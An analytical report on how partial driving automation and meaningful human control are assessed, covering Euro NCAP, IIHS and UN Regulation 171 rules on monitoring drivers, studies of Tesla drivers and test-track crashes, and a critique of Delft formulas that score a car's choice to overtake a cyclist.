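The new rules let a manufacturer delay the warning for a long look away while the automation is on, for example from 3 seconds to 4.5, as long as the normal timing applies when attention is critical. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels another 54 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. The delay could reduce irritating warnings on an empty road, but it relies on the car to recognise when driving conditions become harder, and drivers supervise the car partly because it can get that wrong.

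Euro NCAP has also moved sleep detection from Driver Engagement to Safety Backup, where the cap does not reduce the points a car earns for it. This is reasonable if sleep is an emergency, but it gives a car with a poor engagement score another way to raise its total.

### American ratings and UN Regulation 171

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of safeguards in assisted cars in March 2024, on a scale of good, acceptable, marginal and poor. The ratings do not cover how well the cars drive.

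For a good rating, IIHS wants a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands. Alerts should escalate quickly and reach the driver through more than one sense. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow down and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip. The driver must start or confirm every lane change and be able to steer without the system resisting. The automation should also be unavailable if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

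The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested 14 driver-assistance systems in 2024 and rated none of them good. It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, one system from General Motors and one from Nissan marginal, and the other 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. No system met all the institute's requirements for monitoring the driver.

Euro NCAP and IIHS differ in what they assess as well as in how strict they are. In 2020 Euro NCAP rewarded the car's capability, giving the Model 3 full marks for setting off again by itself after stopping in traffic, using its external sensors to check that the way was clear. IIHS considers whether the driver has returned to the task, so it doesn't want cruise control to resume after a long stop or while the driver is looking elsewhere. IIHS's approach is easier to interpret when judging supervision, because strong braking or lane keeping cannot raise the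 result.

Ratings influence buyers, but UN Regulation 171 affects whether a manufacturer may sell a system in countries that accept UN approvals, including European Union members. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond roughly to partial driving automation. It requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes as well as hands for signs of disengagement. When the driver looks away from the areas relevant to driving, the car must respond within five seconds by asking the driver to look back. If the driver ignores the request, the car must give more insistent warnings and then tell the driver to take control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and stop.

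A car at motorway speed still travels about 180 metres in five seconds, but this limit is much tighter than the one in Regulation 79 and concerns attention more directly. Later amendments to Regulation 171 also permit hands-free driving on motorways under certain conditions. When a driver may take both hands off the wheel, the car loses one of its two sources of evidence about attention and has to rely almost entirely on the camera.

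### Drivers who look and still crash

A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but gaze shows little about what the driver understands. In a study published in 2018 that demonstrated this, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about half an hour while it steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did not avoid it.

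Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers expected the car to deal with the object. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the object but wrongly anticipated what the car would do.

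The 28 percent crash rate comes from 76 participants, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent. The conditions also favoured misplaced trust, since the car had behaved almost faultlessly until then and drivers may expect a test track to be safe. But owners of a good system also experience long runs of faultless driving every day. The result is strong evidence against treating eyes on the road as proof that a driver is ready to act.

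In a field study published in 2024 by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with the system on, they received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 3 miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel, and escalated warnings became much less common after the first week.

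Drivers responded to the warnings very quickly, but IIHS concluded that they had adapted to them in a way that let them carry on with other activities. A nudge of the steering wheel shows that the driver noticed the warning, but a driver can give one without looking up from a phone. The sample was small and involved only one system, which relied on the steering wheel, so camera-based monitoring might have been harder to satisfy. The study still shows why an evaluator should not take fewer escalated warnings as evidence of better supervision. Drivers may have learned how long they can wait before responding.

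Monitoring remains worthwhile despite these results. The reminders in the Volvo experiment kept people looking at the road, which at least gives a driver a chance to react. In Tempe, a camera system that warned the operator about long glances at a mobile device would have addressed her most obvious failure. But neither study shows that warnings improve takeovers. To find out, researchers would have to give warnings to only some drivers, let all of them get used to the car for several weeks, and then compare how the two groups handle an unexpected failure.

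Euro NCAP's procedure cannot settle this question because it does not study how ordinary owners behave after six months of hearing the warnings. Manufacturers submit a description of their monitoring, including evidence for any additional strategy they say keeps drivers engaged. The test laboratory then spot-checks when the system detects distraction and how the car responds, which can establish that a warning sounds on time.

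### The Delft criticism of separate tests

Researchers at Delft think testing cars and drivers separately is part of the problem. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers often misunderstand their role at levels 2 and 3, and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. They thought manufacturers often overstated what their systems could do. They also described existing policies as vague and inconsistently applied, with no clear legal guidance on how to assess meaningful human control.

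Calvert and Zgonnikov note that these statements do not necessarily match their own opinions, but they conclude in their discussion that it is no longer feasible to certify drivers and vehicle technology separately. They argue that regulators need criteria for what users must be able to do, as well as tests of how people and cars interact. The Volvo experiment supports this argument, since a licensed driver and a car with effective reminders might each pass a separate test and still fail in combination.

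The workshop proposed ongoing assessment of drivers, perhaps with short training modules when a system changes, and safety certification that covers software updates. The second proposal addresses a weakness in the ratings. Euro NCAP graded one software version of the Model 3 and noted that Tesla could improve the system remotely. An update could presumably also make the system worse, and the published grade would then be too high.

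The paper offers no test, score or pass mark for such an assessment, and the workshop did not rank its concerns by importance. The paper also describes level 3 as requiring a driver who supervises and stays vigilant, although that requirement stops at level 2. Regulators could accept the criticism of level 2 without accepting this description of level 3.

UN Regulation 171 partly addresses the criticism by requiring manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events, but it does not require drivers to pass any test.

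In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. In April 2024, the agency opened another investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars had crashed after receiving the update.

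## Interviews with Tesla drivers, coded for control

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used interviews with Tesla drivers to judge whether two of the company's systems satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. Earlier evaluations had relied on crashes and hypothetical cases. Interviews can reveal why a driver stopped watching the road, which laboratory tests of warning timing cannot. The researchers concluded that neither system fully satisfies the conditions.

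### Interviews collected for another purpose

The two systems were Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways, and Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), test software that also drives on city streets. Both are partial driving automation. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, had conducted the 103 interviews between February and June 2022 to study how drivers adapt to automation. They recruited volunteers through Tesla owners' forums, social media and referrals from other participants. About 82 percent of participants had access to both systems and the rest only to Autopilot. Ninety-one percent were men, and 30 percent were engineers.

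Tesla itself had chosen the FSD Beta users, favouring drivers with high safety scores and owners such as club presidents. It had warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention.

The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer could add to a fixed list of questions. They took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants read and worked through the questions on their own screens, which reduced the interviewer's influence. Suryana and colleagues excluded four interviews in German and later applied the concept of meaningful human control to the other 99. Nobody had mentioned the concept to participants, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't find out how participants understood or valued such control.

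### Coding answers for tracking

For tracking, the researchers considered only drivers' and the manufacturer's expectations about safety. They looked at four features: automatic emergency braking, front and side collision warnings, blind spot monitoring, and lane departure avoidance. Because no interview question covered these features, they used a program to search the transcripts for related words close together. For emergency braking, for example, it searched for a word such as "emergency" or "urgent" near one such as "braking" or "deceleration".

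The researchers then judged whether the feature in each passage had behaved as Tesla's website describes and whether the driver had expressed a feeling of safety or trust. If both were true, they coded the car as having tracked people's expectations. If only the first was true, it had partially tracked them, and if neither was true, it had not tracked them.

One driver hadn't noticed that the car ahead had stopped suddenly. The Tesla braked by itself and avoided a collision, and the driver was grateful, so this passage met both criteria. Another driver reported having to take over to keep the car from running over a piece of wood at highway speed, and that passage failed both. A third felt unsafe because the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles, which counted as partial tracking.

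Using the manufacturer's description as a standard has a weakness, because a carmaker can meet that standard by promising less. If Tesla's website said that emergency braking might ignore debris, the failure with the piece of wood would match the description.

The rule is also harder to apply than it looks. One driver's car stayed in the left lane as it became a turning lane, then drove straight on. The researchers say that lane departure avoidance worked as intended, since the car stayed in its lane, but they code the passage as a departure from Tesla's description when, by their own rule, it should have been partial tracking.

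### Where the cars failed drivers' expectations

Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance did best. More than 80 percent of the coded mentions of each described a feature that worked as intended and made the driver feel safe. For emergency braking and collision warnings, good and bad reports were about equally common. The researchers also list 14 kinds of situation that drivers described:

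| Feature | Tracked | Partially tracked | Not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lane departure avoidance | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision warnings | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Emergency braking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many of the failures were false alarms or missed hazards. Cars braked for oncoming traffic that was not in their way (drivers call this "phantom braking") or did not react to debris. One driver's display restarted about every three seconds and sounded a collision warning each time. Drivers also complained about features that worked but behaved in ways they disliked, such as a warning about a turning car about 200 metres ahead that had plenty of time to clear the road.

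The table counts kinds of situation, not how often each happened. The interviews include only one example each of sunlight blinding a camera, the turning lane and the parked vehicles. An engineer could use the table to decide what to investigate, but not to determine which fault is most common.

### Feeling safe when the car gets it wrong

An earlier analysis of the same interviews casts doubt on using drivers' feelings as a criterion. In 2024, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. They coded whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons separately from how the driver felt. Their counts for the four tasks add up as follows:

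| | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe or trusted the car | 63 | 15 |
| Driver felt unsafe or lacked trust | 1 | 46 |

Some passages may appear twice, because "comfort" was a search word for both safety and trust. Drivers' feelings of safety and trust usually matched whether the car had tracked their reasons. But in 15 of the 61 cases (about a quarter) in which the car had not tracked the driver's reasons, the driver still felt safe or trusted it. Some drivers explained that they could easily take over. One felt very safe because he or she kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking.

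The 2025 study applied more criteria than the earlier one but used no more interviews. Suryana and colleagues added the manufacturer's expectations, examined particular safety features and assessed tracing. However, they also began to use feelings of safety and trust to judge whether the car had met the driver's expectations. By that measure, the car met the expectations of the driver with a foot on the accelerator, even though that driver felt confident because they were ready to correct the car.

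In the 2025 results, no driver felt positive about a feature that had failed. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because few people would feel positive about an emergency brake that hadn't worked. Drivers could more easily feel safe despite a mistake during the ordinary manoeuvres in the earlier analysis.

### Hands, attention and responsibility

Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing only for drivers, because Tesla makes drivers accept responsibility before they use Autopilot. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. A driver had to know to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel (knowledge), be able to take corrective action (capability), and accept responsibility for operating the car (moral awareness).

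The interviews included direct questions about drivers' hands, alertness and readiness to intervene. The published questionnaire omits the statement about responsibility, which the researchers inferred from participants who read it aloud before replying. One driver met the criterion for moral awareness by saying that a wreck would be the driver's fault, not Tesla's. Another fell short on alertness because they had grown comfortable with the system and stopped paying full attention on familiar roads.

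The researchers grouped similar answers and kept only groups of at least five drivers:

| Criterion | Group of answers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the driving mode | 16 |
| Staying alert | Observes the surroundings | 17 |
| | Answers about highway driving | 7 |
| | Depends on the driving mode | 26 |
| Corrective action | Ready at the steering wheel | 19 |
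| | Ready at the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the driving mode | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agrees to keep control and responsibility | 19 |

These numbers are not percentages of the 99 drivers. The three groups for hands contain at most 68 people, and the table doesn't show what the others said. The numbers therefore don't show that only about a fifth of Tesla drivers accept responsibility for their cars.

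The figure for both hands is particularly doubtful. The question asked whether participants typically kept their hands on the wheel, without specifying both. The researchers give one driver's answer of "I do" as an example of two-handed driving, but that driver may have used one hand. Nordhoff and colleagues drew on more of the questions, including one that asked participants to choose a picture of their hand position, and counted 63 people who drove one-handed with Autopilot. The later study would have counted only 29, even if everyone whose answer depended on the driving mode drove one-handed with Autopilot.

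The table leaves out groups of fewer than five drivers, which matters most for responsibility. It shows no group that rejected responsibility, but up to four drivers could have done so. If one Tesla driver in 20 rejected responsibility, a random sample of 99 would contain fewer than five such drivers about 45 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that the knowledge criterion concerns Tesla's rules, whereas tracing requires someone to understand what the car can do. Nordhoff and colleagues counted 48 participants who had used Autopilot in conditions Tesla had not designed it for. One of them at first used it on ordinary streets, not realising that it was meant for highways. Such a driver could meet every criterion by staying alert, keeping both hands on the wheel, being ready to intervene and accepting all the blame, yet still misunderstand the system.

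A driver who breaks a rule may still know it. Suryana and colleagues say that participants knew they had to stay alert and so formally satisfied this part of tracing, but they later list inconsistent rule-following as a failure of tracing. It is more clearly a failure of supervision. Tracing is supposed to make it possible to hold someone responsible, and a driver who looks away while knowing the risk and accepting responsibility is easy to hold responsible.

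### Confidence and driving mode

Participants were generally more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta and less ready to intervene with Autopilot. Another told Nordhoff and colleagues about switching FSD Beta off 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, often enough to keep almost any driver alert. Drivers trusted Autopilot more, so they looked at the scenery or rested a hand on the wheel. Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers became less prepared to intervene as their confidence grew, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

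This is a plausible explanation, but the interviews can't isolate the effect of confidence. Participants used Autopilot mostly on highways and FSD Beta mostly in cities, where there is more to watch. They had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for 8, and Tesla had given them a stern warning about FSD Beta. A better test would compare more and less confident drivers using the same system on the same roads.

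Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes a stronger conclusion, that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews don't show this. Participants generally accepted responsibility even though many had relaxed, but their readiness declined. Keeping drivers worried would also have a drawback, since 19 participants reported that FSD Beta made driving more stressful.

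### One coder's judgement and volunteers' memories

Deciding whether a passage shows tracking takes judgement, as the turning lane example shows. Suryana and colleagues report no check of agreement between coders, but they acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest such a check for future studies. Nordhoff and colleagues used a single coder for their own earlier analysis and discussed the results among themselves. They argued that using one coder suited categories that emerge during reading.

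A second person could have coded the same passages without seeing the first person's decisions. The percentage of passages on which they agreed would overstate the coding's reliability, because two people who each mark most passages as tracked will often agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 170 of 200 passages, or 85 percent, and each marks 160, or 80 percent, as tracked. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

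Better coding can't remove the limits of self-report. Drivers can't describe a hazard they never noticed, and they may not know how quickly they would react to one. Many of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment might have told an interviewer beforehand that they were ready to intervene. Answers about capability are therefore the weakest evidence in the study, and claims about awareness are not much stronger. In the same interviews, 47 people said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, while 46 described a risk of taking their eyes off the road.

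Participants' admissions are more convincing, because they had little to gain by inventing them. Several told Nordhoff and colleagues that they had nodded off with the automation on, and some had hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the sensor.

The participants were also unusual drivers. Most belonged to online Tesla communities, were willing to talk about their cars for more than an hour, and had been chosen by Tesla for its test programme. They probably understood the systems better than the average owner and may have been more forgiving of faults or more inclined to experiment. The interviews therefore can't show how common any behaviour is among Tesla drivers. But if people with high safety scores fall asleep at the wheel, some ordinary owners probably do too.

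Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data recorded by the car, which would show what drivers did. The interviews would still be needed, because behaviour alone does not show whether the tracing condition holds, as Suryana concludes from a later simulator study that collected ratings after each drive.

The interviews are most useful for finding the reason behind a failure, which a score for hand position would have missed. One driver kept just enough weight on the wheel to satisfy the sensor, and another kept both hands on it mainly to avoid a penalty from the system. These answers suggest that drivers had learned to do what the sensor required, and a designer could respond by monitoring their eyes as well.

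The method produces no overall score, so a regulator could not use it to compare two cars or tell whether a software update improved supervision. To measure the effect of an update, an interviewer would have to ask every driver the same questions before and after it and record every answer, including refusals. The verdict that Tesla's systems do not "fully" satisfy the conditions doesn't help much either. Suryana himself proposes that nobody will ever hear that a system is fully under meaningful human control. If so, every car would get the same verdict.

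### When reasons become expectations

Suryana and colleagues replace the word "reasons" with "expectations", which they define as considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. This definition stays close to the original theory, but in everyday speech an expectation can also be a prediction. For example, a driver who has learned that the car brakes unnecessarily under a certain bridge expects it to do so again, even though the driver has no reason to want that.

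The 2024 analysis contains an example of the opposite mismatch. A driver said Autopilot would move into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues coded this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. The manoeuvre was unexpected, but it helped the car make better progress, which was the most likely reason for changing lanes.

Focusing on drivers' expectations also leaves out people outside the car. Another driver distrusted the system partly because it braked hard when it detected a pedestrian on a crossing, and the researchers counted this as a tracking failure too. The driver may have been right that the car should have braked more gently, but the pedestrian had a strong reason to want it to stop, as did the lawmakers who gave pedestrians priority there. Besides drivers, the 2025 study considered only the manufacturer, though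 the researchers acknowledge that other road users and public authorities also matter.

A car may meet everyone's expectations without responding to their reasons. Interviews can't show whether it does, because a driver can only describe what happened, not what the car would have done in other circumstances. A system that follows painted lines could keep its lane well for thousands of miles and still follow those lines into a building site.

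The group has since returned to a broader definition of reasons as the values, intentions and expectations that justify an action. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and found 13 categories of reasons. The group has also tried giving reasons numerical values. An interviewer could explore ordinary drivers' reasons by asking what they would want the car to do at a crossing, why, and whether they would want the same if they were on foot.

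## Overtaking a cyclist: people's reasons written as numbers

A car is following a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid line down the middle. The driver wants to get past, the cyclist dislikes having a car close behind, and the law forbids crossing the line. A car that satisfies the tracking condition has to respond to all three sets of reasons, although they conflict. Researchers at Delft have used this case in several papers to work out how a car could do that and how an evaluator could score its choice.

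### From society's values to a turn of the wheel

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, ordered reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. At one end of this "proximity scale" are immediate intentions, such as steering left now. At the other are society's values, which are more abstract and affect the car only through more immediate reasons. In between are the driver's plans and manoeuvres, a division that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took partly from the traffic psychologist John Michon. The reasons in the cyclist case could go on the scale like this:

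| Kind of reason | Whose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value (furthest from the car's behaviour) | Society | Nobody should get hurt on the road |
| Norm | Lawmaker | Cars must not cross the solid line |
| Plan | Driver | Get to work on time |
| Plan | Cyclist | Get home safely and in comfort |
| Manoeuvre | Driver | Overtake this cyclist |
| Immediate intention (closest) | Driver | Steer left now |
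| Immediate intention (closest) | Cyclist | Swerve round a pothole |

The scale is ordinal, since only the relative positions matter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules to show how engineers might use the scale. The car responds to a closer reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and it responds to the closest reason that passes this test. The driver's wish to overtake conflicts with the lawmaker's rule, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

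Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also describe a driver, John, who wants to drive past the scene of an accident and go home. His car takes over, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is further along the scale than his plan. They don't advocate such a car. They say that other rules could give the driver more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

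The example rules treat reasons that are more distant on the scale as if they were morally more important. A cyclist who is about to swerve has a very immediate reason to want the car to keep clear, while the driver's plan to be on time is more distant. By the first rule, the driver's plan would block the cyclist's reason. The car does the right thing only because a still more distant norm, against injuring people, blocks the driver's plan. If the cyclist is only uncomfortable, there may be no such norm to protect her, and then her discomfort has no effect on the decision, however great it is. To weigh a large discomfort against a small breach of a rule, a designer needs more than a ranking of reasons.

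### A simulated car that learned when to pass

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, turned two reasons into variables: people's general wish to avoid accidents and feelings of danger, and the driver's wish for a short journey. Their simulated car is at level 4 and decides for itself when to overtake. They define its degree of meaningful human control, MHC, like this:

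MHC = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking = R_safe + R_dur

Tracing = Kn × Cap

R_safe is how well the situation satisfies the reason for safety, and R_dur is how well it satisfies the reason for a short journey. Kn is the knowledge that the car or driver has gained from experience, and Cap is the capacity to overtake well. All four run roughly from 0 to 1. The safety score comes from this formula:

R_safe = [log(a₁ × w_cyc / v) + log(a₂ × w_line / v)] / b

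Here w_cyc is the sideways gap between the car and the cyclist, w_line is the gap between the car and the centre line, and v is the car's speed. The constants a₁, a₂ and b set how sensitive the score is. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The logarithms make the score fall steeply when the car gets very close to something. For the journey, the formula is:

R_dur = c₁ × g(T) + (1 − c₁) × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

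T is the time the car takes to pass the cyclist, g(T) is a term that shrinks as T grows, and v₀ is the speed the driver wants. The constant c₁, set at 0.8, is the share of the score that depends on time rather than speed. The car overtakes when:

2 × Kn × Cap × R_safe > R_dur

The factor of 2 only balances the two sides. Suppose Kn is 0.5, Cap is 0.9 and R_safe is 0.6, which makes the left side 0.54. The car waits while R_dur is 0.7, but R_dur falls over time, and the car pulls out once R_dur drops below 0.54. If more experience raised Kn to 0.9, the left side would be 0.97 and the car would pull out almost at once.

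The simulated car met the cyclist 200 times and had up to a minute to pass each time. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and weaved, partly at random, while the car's target speed was 12 metres per second. Once the car started to overtake, it did not re-evaluate that decision. If the cyclist moved into its path, the model recorded a bad experience, which lowered Cap and added a centimetre to the car's future target gap. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner and the MHC score rose, but the car did not learn to pass more slowly.

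Part of the rise was built in, because Kn starts at 0.4 and grows with every encounter, even one that goes badly. Kn is also a strange measure of tracing, because it can go up even if no human has learned anything. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers know their role, and leave moral awareness out of the formula.

A more basic problem is that the safety formula does not reproduce the published results when the gaps are in metres. In the simulation, the car and the cyclist share 1.2 metres of free width. If the car leaves 0.6 metres on each side at 12 metres per second, both logarithms are negative with the published constants (a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 5), so R_safe is 0 and the car never overtakes. With the gaps in centimetres and natural logarithms, R_safe would be 0.64, so the model may have used different units. Even then, a car that passed 10 centimetres from the cyclist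 and 110 from the line would score 0.41, because adding the logarithms lets the wide gap make up for the narrow one. Using only the smaller gap would avoid this.

Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that they had to assume a lot. They call it arbitrary to add tracking and tracing with equal weights, and know of no evidence for or against doing so. They multiply knowledge by capacity because either is useless without the other. They chose the constants to keep the model stable, and left out laws, social norms and moral values because they considered them too complex. The formulas therefore leave out the lawmaker, whose rule can make overtaking a cyclist a dilemma.

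### Three people's reasons and an alarm

Suryana's dissertation, which he defended in June 2026, includes the lawmaker again. He first asks which reasons matter, then writes them as functions, and uses the functions to monitor a car and compare manoeuvres.

For the first step, the Delft group asked experts on automated vehicles about the cyclist. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), only one expert explicitly said that the car should stay behind, and this was the only expert with a background in automated vehicle law. Others expected the car to overtake, most often for efficiency, and several thought the driver would take over and pass the cyclist. A panel with more legal experts might well have given the law more weight.

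Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, identified three people with a stake in the manoeuvre and gave each a score from 0 to 1, which they update continually:

- The lawmaker's score is 1 while the car is in its own lane and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
- The driver's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds at that distance, it is e^(−0.2(t − 10)).
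- The cyclist's score is a distance score multiplied by a time score. The distance score falls below 1 when the car is within 8 metres, and the time score does so when the car has been that close for more than 5 seconds.

The constant e is about 2.718, and each score drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Suryana and colleagues based the thresholds on studies of drivers and cyclists.

The car uses a floor rule as an alarm and looks for a new route if anyone's score falls below 0.7. The route planner normally treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle, but after an alarm it can relax that restriction. In a simulation without the alarm, the car followed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the alarm, the driver's low score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The lawmaker's and cyclist's scores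 dipped as the car passed and then recovered.

The clock in the driver's score runs only when the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist. A car that dropped back to 13 metres and followed her for an hour would therefore score a perfect 1 from all three people and never set off the alarm, even though the driver would be very late.

Overtaking has the opposite problem. If the distance score falls at the same rate as the others, the car has to stay more than 6.2 metres from the cyclist to keep her score above 0.7, which is hardly possible on a two-lane road. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons. It only signals that the manoeuvre should be reconsidered, and something else has to choose the new one.

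### Two manoeuvres and a change of weights

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, supply a way to choose. With one reason per person, the score S of a manoeuvre is:

S = B × (w_L × F_L + w_D × F_D + w_C × F_C)

F_L, F_D and F_C are the average scores of the lawmaker, driver and cyclist over the whole manoeuvre. The weights w_L, w_D and w_C show how much each person's score counts, and add up to 1. The balance factor B is 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is 0. In the full formula, each person can also have several reasons, each with its own weight.

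Suppose an evaluator gives the two obvious manoeuvres these scores, which are made up for illustration:

| | Lawmaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Overtake | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

With equal weights, the car should overtake. If the lawmaker's weight rises to 0.7 and the other two share the rest, the car should stay behind in the same situation. The choice changes when the lawmaker's weight reaches about 0.54.

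The totals in the table leave out the balance factor, B. For the unequal weights, B is about 0.25, which reduces the totals to 0.21 and 0.18, and staying behind still scores highest. B is the same for every manoeuvre, so it cannot change which one comes first. It can only produce a tie, by reducing every score to 0 when someone's weight is 0. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless suggest that designers may sometimes have to change B as well as the weights to get a different decision.

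In the paper's simulation, the cyclist rode at 5 kilometres per hour on a road 7 metres wide with no oncoming traffic. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. When everyone's reasons had equal weight, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. A high weight for the cyclist's reasons favoured the large gap, and a high weight for the lawmaker's favoured staying behind. Near the boundaries between weights that favoured different options, a slight change in the weights was enough to change the choice.

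Worryingly, the smallest gap scored best, possibly because the formula averages each score over time. If the cyclist's score is 0.25 for the 2 seconds when the car is right beside her and 1 for the other 18 seconds, her average is 0.93, so a frightening pass scores almost the same as a comfortable one. An evaluator who cares about near misses should also report the lowest score each person reached during the manoeuvre.

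### Whether reasons can have numbers

Critics can object that numbers are the wrong way to represent reasons. The score measures how well one manoeuvre suits three people in one situation, but not whether the car would act differently if their reasons changed. A car that always overtakes would score well in this simulation because the other lane is empty, even though it isn't responding to anyone's reasons.

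Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action. He adds that a method that tracks the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. The driver's score measures impatience, which may not be a reason for the car to break the law. A driver taking someone to hospital has a much better reason to hurry, but the formula would give both drivers the same score.

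The group's own interviews also led Suryana to conclude that people's reasons depend on context and do not work as fixed values or isolated cost terms. Yet in the simulations each person has a single function with fixed thresholds, which looks rather like an isolated cost term.

A related objection is that the weights hide a moral decision, though much of that decision is hidden in the functions, where people are even less likely to look for it. By the formulas above, the lawmaker's score falls from 1 to 0.82 when the car is a metre over the line, and the driver's score falls by the same amount after one second of waiting beyond the first ten. With equal weights, that extra second of waiting counts as much as a metre on the wrong side of the road. Nobody seems to have argued for this exchange rate, which follows from using the constant 0.2 in both formulas.

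Suryana and colleagues recognise that the lawmaker might also say a car either obeys the rule or breaks it. If overtaking scored 0 for the lawmaker in the example above, its total with equal weights would drop to 0.53, and the car should stay behind instead of overtaking, even though the weights haven't changed.

The Delft researchers reply that designers need numbers. Calvert and Mecacci accept that quantifying values may involve arbitrary choices, and say that the figures make most sense as comparisons, such as whether control has increased since an earlier moment. Suryana and colleagues do not claim to know the right weights. They argue that explicit weights let people examine the trade-offs, and that a regulator could check a car's planned behaviour against them without seeing the manufacturer's software. An investigator could also use a car's decision to infer something about the weights.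 If the car in the example overtook, the lawmaker's weight must have been below 0.54, assuming that the scores were right and the other two people had equal weights.

The reply is partly convincing. A car has to do something when it comes up behind a cyclist, and programming it always to obey the line is also a moral choice, though a less visible one. But publishing the weights isn't enough for an open debate. Few people could say whether a lawmaker deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, but many would have a view on how long a driver should wait before the car may cross a solid line. A manufacturer should publish the thresholds and exchange rates in those terms, along with the situations in which a small change would alter what the car does.

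A different experiment could address the complaint about responsiveness, which the numbers don't resolve. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses the same cyclist scenario to evaluate vision-language models, which work with both images and text. It puts people's reasons into the model's instructions to test how they affect its decision. This is closer to the original idea of tracking than a score for a single manoeuvre. An evaluator could test the Delft formulas in a similar way by adding an oncoming truck or an ambulance and checking whether the car's choice changes as people would want.

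### What the driver's score leaves out

The formulas represent the driver as someone with a preference. Her score depends on how long the car keeps her close behind the cyclist, not on whether she is watching the road, so the car could get the maximum score for tracking even if she were asleep.

That is reasonable for the level 4 car that Calvert and Mecacci simulated, because it doesn't rely on a driver. But the scenario in the later scoring paper comes from a real case in which Tesla's FSD Beta, a level 2 system, stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. A driver supervising that system might take over and pass the cyclist herself. To judge whether she could do this safely, an evaluator would have to find out whether she had noticed an oncoming car and knew how the system would react when she turned the wheel.

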